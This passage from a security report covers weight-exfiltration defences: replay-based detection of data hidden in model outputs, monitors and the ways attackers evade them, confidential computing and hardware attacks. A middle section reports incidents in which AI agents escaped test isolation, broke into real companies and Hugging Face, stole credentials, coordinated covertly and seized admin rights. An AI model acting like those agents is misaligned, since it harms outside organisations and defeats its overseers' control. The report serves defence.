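Rinberg and colleagues did not try to guess what method a thief would use. They described the theft as a game and looked for a limit that holds for any method. The attacker controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside, and the two may agree on a plan beforehand. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and has to pass it on through an answer. A "warden" compares the answer with the seed. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses, and otherwise the attacker wins only if the accomplice recovers the entire string. The warden is secure to the degree (*α*, *ε*) if it flags honest answers with a probability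 of at most *α* and if

chance that the attacker wins − 2^(−*n*) ≤ *ε*

where 2^(−*n*) is the accomplice's chance of simply guessing the string.

The limit follows from counting the tokens that the warden would accept at each position:

bits leaked per answer ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

The attacker can hide data only by choosing among the tokens the warden accepts, so they can send nothing when it accepts one token and at most one bit when it accepts two.

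The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and used 500 real chatbot prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leak was at most 0.5 per cent of what the tokens could carry in theory, and the warden wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of honest tokens. This limit slows theft at least 200-fold, so if a service sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take at least 200 days instead of one.

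The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a theoretical maximum of about 16 bits per token, which a thief could reach only by sending gibberish that even a perplexity filter would catch. The developer could therefore get some of the slowdown from a simpler filter. The thief can also compress the weights first, and a 16-fold reduction would cut the 200 days to less than two weeks. However, the limit is a worst case, and a real thief would probably extract less.

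The limit is about 0.08 bits per token. Greenblatt's plan was to compress all answers, and he hoped to reach 0.1 bits per token. If the developer achieved that and capped traffic at that level, replaying the answers would hardly tighten the limit. Roger's test achieved roughly 1 bit per token, and with a cap at that level, replays would reduce the possible leak about twelvefold.

Rinberg and colleagues left open whether an attacker could find prompts that make the warden less effective. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can find such prompts, and that they can double the leak and cut the slowdown to about 100-fold.

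The developer can regain some of this by keeping the seed from the accomplice outside, who then cannot tell which tokens the warden expected. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that about 2 per cent of positions have more than one acceptable token, typically two. The compromised server still has the seed, but if it has too little time to search for favourable answers, the limit falls to slightly over 0.02 bits per token under what they called a very simplified model.

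### Adding up the evidence

If 0.01 per cent of tokens raise a false alarm, an answer of 500 tokens has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one. A security team could not investigate one answer in twenty. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, worked out a way to do this. (Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the two earlier papers on replays.) Their monitor treats each answer as a bet against the server's honesty. It starts with 1 point of evidence. After each answer, it checks whether the answer contained a departure too wide to be a near-tie, and multiplies the evidence by

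1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if there was such a departure and 0 if not, *q* is the highest plausible rate of such departures in honest answers, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the answer.

Suppose that up to 20 per cent of honest answers contain such a departure and that the bet is 2. An answer with a departure multiplies the evidence by 2.6, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.6. For an honest server at the 20 per cent limit, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If a thief raises the rate to 50 per cent, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 24 answers, and the monitor sounds the alarm.

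The threshold of 200 comes from a theorem about fair bets. Someone who starts with 1 point and never has the odds in their favour has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allowed another 0.5 per cent for the risk of having measured the honest rate wrongly, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent, even if the monitor runs for years. The real monitor runs seven such bets at once, each with a different definition of "too wide", and averages the results.

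They tested it on four open models. For each model, they measured the honest rates on one set of answers, then simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers from a compromised server.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Honest answers with at least one difference | Attacker without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Attacker with the seed, at the fastest rate tested: streams flagged |
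|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% |

The monitor flagged every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed, and no honest streams. A developer can assume the attacker lacks the seed only if it keeps the seed out of the attacker's reach, for example by running the sampler on a separate machine. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried a rule that flags a stream at the first token that Rinberg's method classes as dangerous. This rule flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every stream from the attacker without the seed. The result shows why a company cannot simply react to single tokens, though Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their classes this way.

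An attacker who knows the seed can make the departures look like rounding differences, but doing so reduces how much data they can send. The fastest rates tested were between 0.03 and 0.05 bits per token. At the slowest rates, around 0.01 bits per token or less, the monitor flagged 5.6 per cent of the streams on Qwen3-32B and none on the other models.

The monitor did worst on two models that are both mixtures of experts, and their answers are also the noisiest when no data is hidden in them. This is worrying because many of the largest models have the same design. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warned that four models are too few to attribute the result to the design, since the models also differ in other ways. Each test's 1,000 streams also reused the same 250 answers in different orders, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform on another company's system.

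The leaks that it missed would be a very slow way to steal the weights. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 82 trillion tokens to send out the 5 TB model from the earlier example, even after compressing it 16-fold to 310 GB. That is nearly everything the hypothetical service sent out in six months. The same rate is ample for a small secret. The 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B came to about 70,000 tokens, enough for some 2,100 bits, or eight 256-bit encryption keys. One such key might unlock a backup of the weights that the thief has copied from somewhere else.

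### What the check needs

These checks work only if the intruder has not also taken over the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues suggested running the verifier on its own hardware and software, having a separate team operate it, or keeping it almost entirely disconnected. These precautions are easier for a verifier than for an inference server because no customer is waiting for it. The verifier is also a target because it holds a copy of the weights, but it only has to report whether answers passed, so the developer can cap its outbound traffic far more tightly than an inference server's.

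The records must also be genuine, because the verifier will check the wrong text if the intruder can send an answer that the gateway does not log or can alter the log afterwards. The intruder must not be able to influence the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will pick. The method covers only the words of an answer, and Rinberg and colleagues assumed that other defences deal with signals hidden elsewhere, such as in the timing of messages.

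The verifier needs little extra computing because it reads existing outputs rather than generating new ones, and it checks only a sample. Calibration may be more of a burden. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' guarantee on false alarms holds only while the model, chips, software and mix of prompts stay as they were when the developer measured the honest rates. A company that updates its serving software every week might have to remeasure them every week. If an intruder is active during the measurement, the monitor will treat the theft as normal.

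Many companies also speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Neither Rinberg's team nor Karvonen's tested replays on such a system, although both described how to adapt the method. Some versions of speculative decoding accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from when hiding data.

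Replays also reveal faults, so a developer might run them even if it thought theft unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed, sometimes inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. In their own tests, Token-DiFR detected from about 300 tokens that a server was running a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. An alarm is therefore as likely to come from a faulty server as from a thief, and the security team has to find out which. In the meantime, it can isolate the machine, slow down the accounts involved, or hold back suspicious answers and regenerate them on another server.

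## Network isolation that failed: the AI testing incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack to determine which safeguards it needs. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. The developer switches off the filters that would normally block this activity, so the test's safety depends largely on the network isolation that is supposed to keep the model away from real computers. In 2026 this isolation failed at several companies. Their reports describe in unusual detail how network-level limits on outbound traffic fail in practice. No company reported losing model weights in these incidents.

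### An open connection that nobody checked

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests built by the security company Irregular, an outside partner. The test environments were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. In one test, it reached the internet through the practice targets, which also had access.

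| Model | Whose real systems it entered | What it took or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties, after it was unable to abort its task | Few details published |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and user data; it also deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company that automatically installed a malicious package the model had published | Credentials, which it used to enter a live database |
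| Internal research model | An unrelated company close to its target on the network | Files; it also installed a remote-control script |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The other three happened in April or later, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, one day after it began looking, which it did only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

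Anthropic already had evidence of the incidents in its records. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live alarm would have left ample time to intervene.

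In July, Anthropic argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it partly retracted this, concluding that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. Either way, telling a model it has no internet access does not block the connection, and it gives the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

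Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block every connection except the one to the model, to verify this before each evaluation, and to monitor the tests live. For its own tests, it built a system that stops a task if the model unexpectedly gets internet access. A review of recent internal tests found more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

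Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April 2026. This suggests that at least some clusters were still more open almost a year after the company announced limits on outbound traffic to protect its weights.

Irregular's mistake affected a second developer. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models broke into a real website during a misconfigured Irregular test, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

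### The approved exception at OpenAI

OpenAI's own test environment did block direct connections. OpenAI (2026) called it "highly isolated", with one exception that let AI agents install software packages. The agents could reach an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory, that downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies, so the agents did not need to contact public websites themselves.

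This setup resembles the usual default-deny firewall with a proxy for approved traffic. It failed because Artifactory had its own internet access and contained undiscovered security flaws. The agents found some of these flaws and used the service to reach other addresses. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to connect directly on 9 July. The outbound controls, which covered only direct connections, blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through Artifactory.

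The service also let agents in supposedly separate tests leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked.

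OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw forbidden internet access around this time, but OpenAI did not stop it |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alarm | Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
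| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research computers | An alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

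The rebuilt Artifactory kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about and removed a shared password. But the service was still connected to both the agents and the internet, so the agents needed only one more unknown flaw to get online. The people leading the July response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only a week after the event, Fortune (2026) reported. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

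The agents took four private code repositories, a 731 MB file, a 16 MB archive and many credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The 731 MB file is about 0.15 per cent the size of a 500 GB copy of a model's weights. It also travelled into OpenAI's network, so a cap on outbound volume would not have counted it. Some small but valuable data went out, including a cryptographic key that gave administrator access to Artifactory.

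### The attack on OpenAI's research computers

The 19 July incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator rights. They then gained full control of a cluster of research computers. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

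The agents then created public entry points to the network, which may have exposed part of the research environment to internet traffic. This is the clearest example in any of the reports of an intruder using administrator rights to change a network-level boundary. Those rights would not have allowed it to change a physical boundary.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests at 17:37. The agents did much of the damage after the alarm, even though five and a half hours is a respectable response time for a human team. METR did not investigate these events or OpenAI's repairs, so the public account comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

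On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outbound access from the test environment and later removed Artifactory from it. It also blocked the creation of new public entry points. Its longer-term design restricts outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised job from changing its own boundary, and alarms flag unusual volumes of data.

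According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company aims to prevent a single compromised service from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI also moved the weights of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack to restricted storage and tightened access to weights more generally. The changes delayed training, and in late August OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold.

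### What an egress rule depends on

An egress rule that allows too much is easy to miss because everything still works and nobody has a reason to report it, whereas people complain within minutes if a rule blocks something they need. Irregular's tests could run for months with an open connection because the exercises still produced results. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each test would probably have exposed the problem, although in the case where the route led through the practice targets, someone would have had to try it from those machines too.

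The rule also has to cover indirect routes. OpenAI's firewall blocked direct connections, but the agents could use any approved service with wider access than their own. An inference server's approved destinations, such as its source of updates, could give an intruder a similar route. A company that protects weights this way has to secure each of those services as carefully as the firewall, or put a second barrier behind them. OpenAI chose the second barrier, which makes sense because its agents had found several previously unknown flaws in one product within weeks.

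Finally, someone has to notice when the rule fails and act on it. To show how much this matters, the table applies OpenAI's response times to a hypothetical theft through a connection capped by the example token bucket, which has a 10 GB burst and refills at 1 megabyte per second.

| Time until someone cuts the connection | Where the figure comes from | Most that a thief could send |
|---|---|---|
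| 5.5 hours | 19 July, from the alarm to the first shutdowns | 30 GB |
| 12 days | From the agents' return to the internet on 8 July until 20 July | 1,047 GB |
| 55 days | From the agents' first internet access through Artifactory until 20 July | 4,762 GB |

Under the same cap, a thief could take at most 6 per cent of a 500 GB file in the first case, but two complete copies in the second. OpenAI was slow in July partly because staff had seen several warnings and underestimated them, so a better alarm alone would not have fixed the problem.

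The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access for an evaluation that began on 25 July, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic used it to take unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Alarms based on data transfers can therefore help even where no rule blocks the traffic.

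### How far the cases apply to weight stores

None of these environments was built to store weights, and a test environment is much harder to lock down than a weight store. Models must be able to write and run new code in a test environment, so an allowlist of programs would either have blocked the test or approved the tools the agents used. The agents also needed a changing set of software packages. An inference server has a steadier workload and can run with far fewer exceptions.

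Anthropic says its tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If so, the four incidents are not evidence that its egress limits on weights failed. But they show that the company could believe for months that an open connection was closed, which is a reason for outside checks on the limits it does not describe publicly.

The reports also provide little evidence about bandwidth and volume caps. The controls that failed restricted where data could go, and neither company describes a cap on how much could leave the test environments. No one was trying to move a file of hundreds of gigabytes. The size of the weights file would make a thief's task harder than the agents' was, but a thief might also be more discreet than OpenAI's agents, which sent so much traffic that they crashed the service they depended on.

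The attack of 19 July came closest to a theft of weights, because the agents gained administrator rights on research computers and read 956 passwords and keys. OpenAI has not said whether any of these could have helped someone reach a copy of the weights.

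## Confidential computing: releasing weights only to approved code

An intruder with administrator rights can usually add programs to a machine's allowlist or read the memory of running programs. OpenAI's agents gained such rights on the company's research computers. Confidential computing, a hardware-level counterpart of allowlisting, should protect the weights even from an intruder with these rights. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved code. The hardware signs this proof, called an attestation, with a built-in key.

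The approved program decrypts and uses the weights in an isolated area of the processor and its memory. The hardware keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of this area and encrypts the area's data in the machine's memory chips.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how to serve a language model while releasing its weights only to approved code. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is the company whose misconfigured tests gave Claude internet access. The design assumes that the thief controls everything outside the isolated area, including the host computer, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

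### From start-up to answer

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's server. The server goes through the first five steps below when it starts, and repeats the sixth for every question.

1. The server starts up. With secure boot, the hardware checks the signature on each piece of start-up software and refuses to run anything without a valid one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe measured boot instead, which blocks nothing but records each piece for a later check.
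2. The hardware measures the software, which means computing hashes of the start-up code, the operating system and the program that will run the model.
3. The program, now in its isolated area, creates a temporary pair of keys: a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private one for reading it. It then requests an attestation document from the hardware, which puts the measurements and the public key into the document and signs it.
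4. The program sends the document to the key service. The service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it back. The host's operating system passes this message along but cannot read it.
5. The program copies in the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the isolated area and loads the model.
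6. A customer's question arrives in encrypted form. The program decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it out through the area's only channel.

The developer can simplify the sixth step by letting the cloud company decrypt the questions and pass them in. This protects the weights just as well, but the cloud company can then read what customers write.

The key service's record of approved measurements works as an allowlist. Google's Borg system similarly withholds a service's identity from unreviewed code, but it relies on Google's own software, rather than the chip, to attest to the code. The list can be very short. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load many models and contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect it and it may seldom need to change.

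### What administrator rights no longer give a thief

The table shows how the two kinds of server should respond to a thief who has administrator rights, if the hardware works as intended.

| What the thief tries | Server with an ordinary allowlist | Server with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program of their own | Works once they add it to the list | The program may run, but gets no key |
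| Alter the program that runs the model | Works if they also update the list | The measurement changes, so the program gets no key |
| Read that program's memory | Reveals the weights | Reveals encrypted data |
| Copy the weights from storage | Works if the server can read the file | Yields an encrypted file |
| Put questions to the model | Works | Works |
| Change the rules of the key service | There is no such service | Yields the key, if their rights extend that far |

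The last row is a serious weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker can find the encrypted weights in storage, give themselves permission to use the key, and decrypt the weights without accessing the isolated area.

The developer can reduce this risk by choosing where to run the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the company could use it to decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machine avoids this but is hard to build securely. The developer can also generate and keep the key inside the isolated area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. Some isolated areas have no permanent storage, so the developer may have to keep one running all the time to preserve the key.

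The server needs the decryption key only when it loads the weights, so for especially dangerous models the developer can keep the key service offline the rest of the time. A thief can still copy the encrypted file and keep it, hoping to steal the key later or to benefit from a breakthrough in code-breaking.

### Two ways to include the accelerators

Language models run on GPUs and other accelerators, which are separate from the server's main processor, the CPU. The developer has to extend the protection to these chips, because the weights must be sent to them and stay there while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways of doing this.

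An accelerator with native support has its own isolated area. It receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them internally, switches off debugging tools and provides its own attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. In a looser version, an isolated area on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the weights are safe only if both chips are secure.

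The alternative is a bridge, which attaches an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's isolated area. Hardware can ensure that only the isolated area can access the accelerator. Or the developer can treat a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that may share a server with others) as the isolated area, but then that area includes an operating system and its potential flaws. Either way, the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a bridge "is not airtight" and that the accelerator still needs protections of its own, such as memory encryption. Native support is better where the chip offers it.

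Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing natively, but they still rely on the CPU. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, notes that the Blackwell generation depends on a protected CPU both to isolate its memory and to verify code. A thief who defeats Intel's or AMD's protection may therefore defeat Nvidia's too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, adds that Nvidia layered the new protections over older components to keep existing software working. Data moves between the CPU and GPU along several paths with different formats, which gives an attacker more possible targets and makes the system's guarantees harder to assess.

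A frontier model also needs several accelerators. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 183 GB of usable memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least six. The links between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their paper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Blackwell can encrypt the links.

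### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's protections several times since autumn 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported on Battering RAM, an attack on servers with an older type of memory. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed the first such attack on the memory in current servers (*TEE.fail*, 2026). In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues followed with an attack that uses $159 worth of parts (*DDRop*, 2026). They consider it the first to tamper with data, rather than only read it, on a current, fully updated Intel system, according to The Hacker News (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

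Two further attacks, *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*, need no physical access.

| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the server | Read protected data on Intel machines; could add backdoors to protected machines on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted Intel's attestation keys and a signing key from a protected AMD machine; passed Nvidia's attestation with no protection running |
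| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the server's software | On Intel, read a protected machine's memory and forged attestation; also affects AMD |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | On AMD, read and changed protected memory, and forged attestation |
| SKYFALL | Privileged software on the host | Recovered data from protected AMD machines |

Forged attestation is the most dangerous of these results for model weights, because the key service could send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues could use an extracted Intel key to sign false attestation documents on any computer. A thief might therefore need physical access only to their own server, not to the developer's data centre. They would still have to obtain the encrypted weights and reach the key service.

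A developer can guard against this by approving individual processors as well as programs. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing specific CPUs in secure locations and having the key service refuse all others. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, and proposes checking the attestation against a second signed statement from the cloud provider. This helps against outsiders but requires trusting the provider.

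The chip makers say they do not promise to prevent physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives this as its reason for not planning a fix for TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in its current processors. Nvidia acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it in June 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

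Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejected this defence. He wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these systems are supposed to withstand, since they are partly meant to keep data from the company that runs the servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design trusts the owner of the hardware but distrusts the operator of the host software, though the same company usually fills both roles.

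The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters little to a developer with its own guarded site, which mainly needs protection from remote intruders. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that closely guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks because someone has to install a device in the machine. The exclusion matters much more to a developer that rents servers from a rival, as Anthropic does from Google. Some attacks need only a brief visit, which supports the critic who doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against a cloud provider's own staff. RAND's recommendation for SL4 and SL5 also requires the isolated area to withstand physical attacks, which Intel and AMD expressly do not promise.

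Mior and SKYFALL are worrying for a different reason. They need only the kind of control over the host that confidential computing is supposed to make harmless, so they contradict parts of the comparison above with ordinary allowlisting. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, but they don't accept responsibility for all of them. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on tracing a protected machine's memory use from the host, classed the techniques as known and out of scope.

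### Flaws in the approved code

Attestation shows which program a machine has loaded, but not whether the program is safe. A bug in how the program reads customers' input could let an attacker run code inside the isolated area, where the weights are unencrypted. The hardware would not detect this, because the program's measurement at start-up was correct.

The program also contains other people's code, such as a Python interpreter and machine-learning libraries. Malicious code hidden in one of these components could get into the isolated area, as the SolarWinds attackers' code got into Orion. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty software package and adding only what the program needs. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. The developer and the cloud company can then each compile the program and compare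 the results, so neither has to trust the other's build system.

As with an ordinary allowlist, someone must also remove outdated versions. If the key service still accepts the measurement of a flawed old version, an attacker can start that version and receive the key. The key service must reject programs running in debug mode, which lets outsiders watch what happens inside them.

These risks are greater for code that changes often. Approving a new measurement for every edit would also be as impractical for researchers as approving every script. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers running finished models, but not training or research on models' internal workings.

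### Combining approved operations

Even code without bugs can leak the weights if an intruder can decide how to combine its parts. To run a model, an accelerator performs many small operations, such as moving data within its memory or sending out a finished answer. Each is harmless in normal use and would pass a review. But an intruder could make the accelerator move part of the weights to where it normally puts answers, then send them out as an answer. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

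They consider two solutions promising. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design named after Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It protects the weights without relying on the CPU, because the accelerator blocks the host from accessing its memory. The accelerator's firmware also attests to the sequence of tasks, so approved operations in an unapproved order should fail the check. This would address both Blackwell's dependence on the CPU and composition attacks. It should also make attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop less useful, since both target the CPU's memory, though an attacker could still try to open the accelerator.

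A developer cannot add these features to chips it has already bought. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security takes years to develop, so AI companies have to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed.

The other solution needs no help from the chip maker. The developer merges many small operations into a few larger ones, called fused kernels, and verifies that they cannot leak data alone or in combination. An intruder then has fewer operations to rearrange, but the software is harder to write. A cap on outbound data would limit the damage if the developer missed a leak.

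### Use in 2026, and the cost in speed

The main cloud companies already sell the basic components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs provide some of the guarantees the design needs. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates Google's announcement of protected computing clusters with Nvidia H100 chips to May 2025. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts model weights from protected machines.

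It is unclear how far AI developers use confidential computing for their own strongest models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out design principles but do not describe the servers that run Claude. Meta uses the technology for WhatsApp's Private Processing, an AI service meant to hide users' messages from Meta. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Private Processing among the systems affected by a weakness in how users connect to protected servers. A user's device could verify a genuine server but send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

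The protection also slows the model by 1 to 40 per cent. Chrapek and Copik (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) and Wang, Waqas and Smith (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026) tested the older H100, while Asad and Grunseid tested the B200.

| Test | Chip and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100, answering | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google's cloud, answering | 15.0% and 17.5%, for two models |
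| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, with tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues themselves report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they calculated the gap relative to the slower, protected run. These figures are better for budgeting because a company would need about that percentage more machines to serve the same customers. People also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

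The results vary so much because the encryption slows communication but hardly affects calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test that sent about 181 instructions one at a time for each step, the protected system took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one. When they bundled the instructions, it took only 4 per cent longer. Larger batches also spread the delay over more work, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on another Nvidia chip, the H200, shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

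Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reporting a small slowdown, but they also published the bad results and explained how to avoid them. A slowdown of a few per cent therefore looks achievable for a company with good engineers, and would be a modest drawback compared with the benefit of preventing administrators from accessing the weights.

Training is more expensive to protect. If the 10–13 per cent loss also applied to a training run that normally costs $200 million, it would add more than $20 million. Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server, and did not measure the encrypted traffic between servers that a run of this size requires. A developer that trains its model without this protection will have unencrypted copies of the weights at the end. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying these once the encrypted version is ready, because they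 are easier to steal.

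## Physical limits on outbound data: the SL5 draft standard and RAND's inference data center

Confidential computing fails if someone forges an attestation or finds a serious flaw in the approved code. Two designs from 2026 add a limit that should hold even then. The SL5 draft standard caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and RAND's plan for an inference data centre uses one-way connections. Both put the limit in physical equipment, so OpenAI's agents could not have changed it with the administrator rights they gained in July 2026.

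### An air-gapped network with weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of the draft standard in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit group hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches that level. The first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The aim is to let developers who have made these preparations activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

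Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. For each control, the draft reprints NIST's general wording, fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves for organisations, and adds AI-specific guidance. Companies that already follow the catalogue can therefore see what is new. In a code such as SC-7(10), the letters give the control's family (here, system and communications protection), and the number in brackets marks an addition to the basic control.

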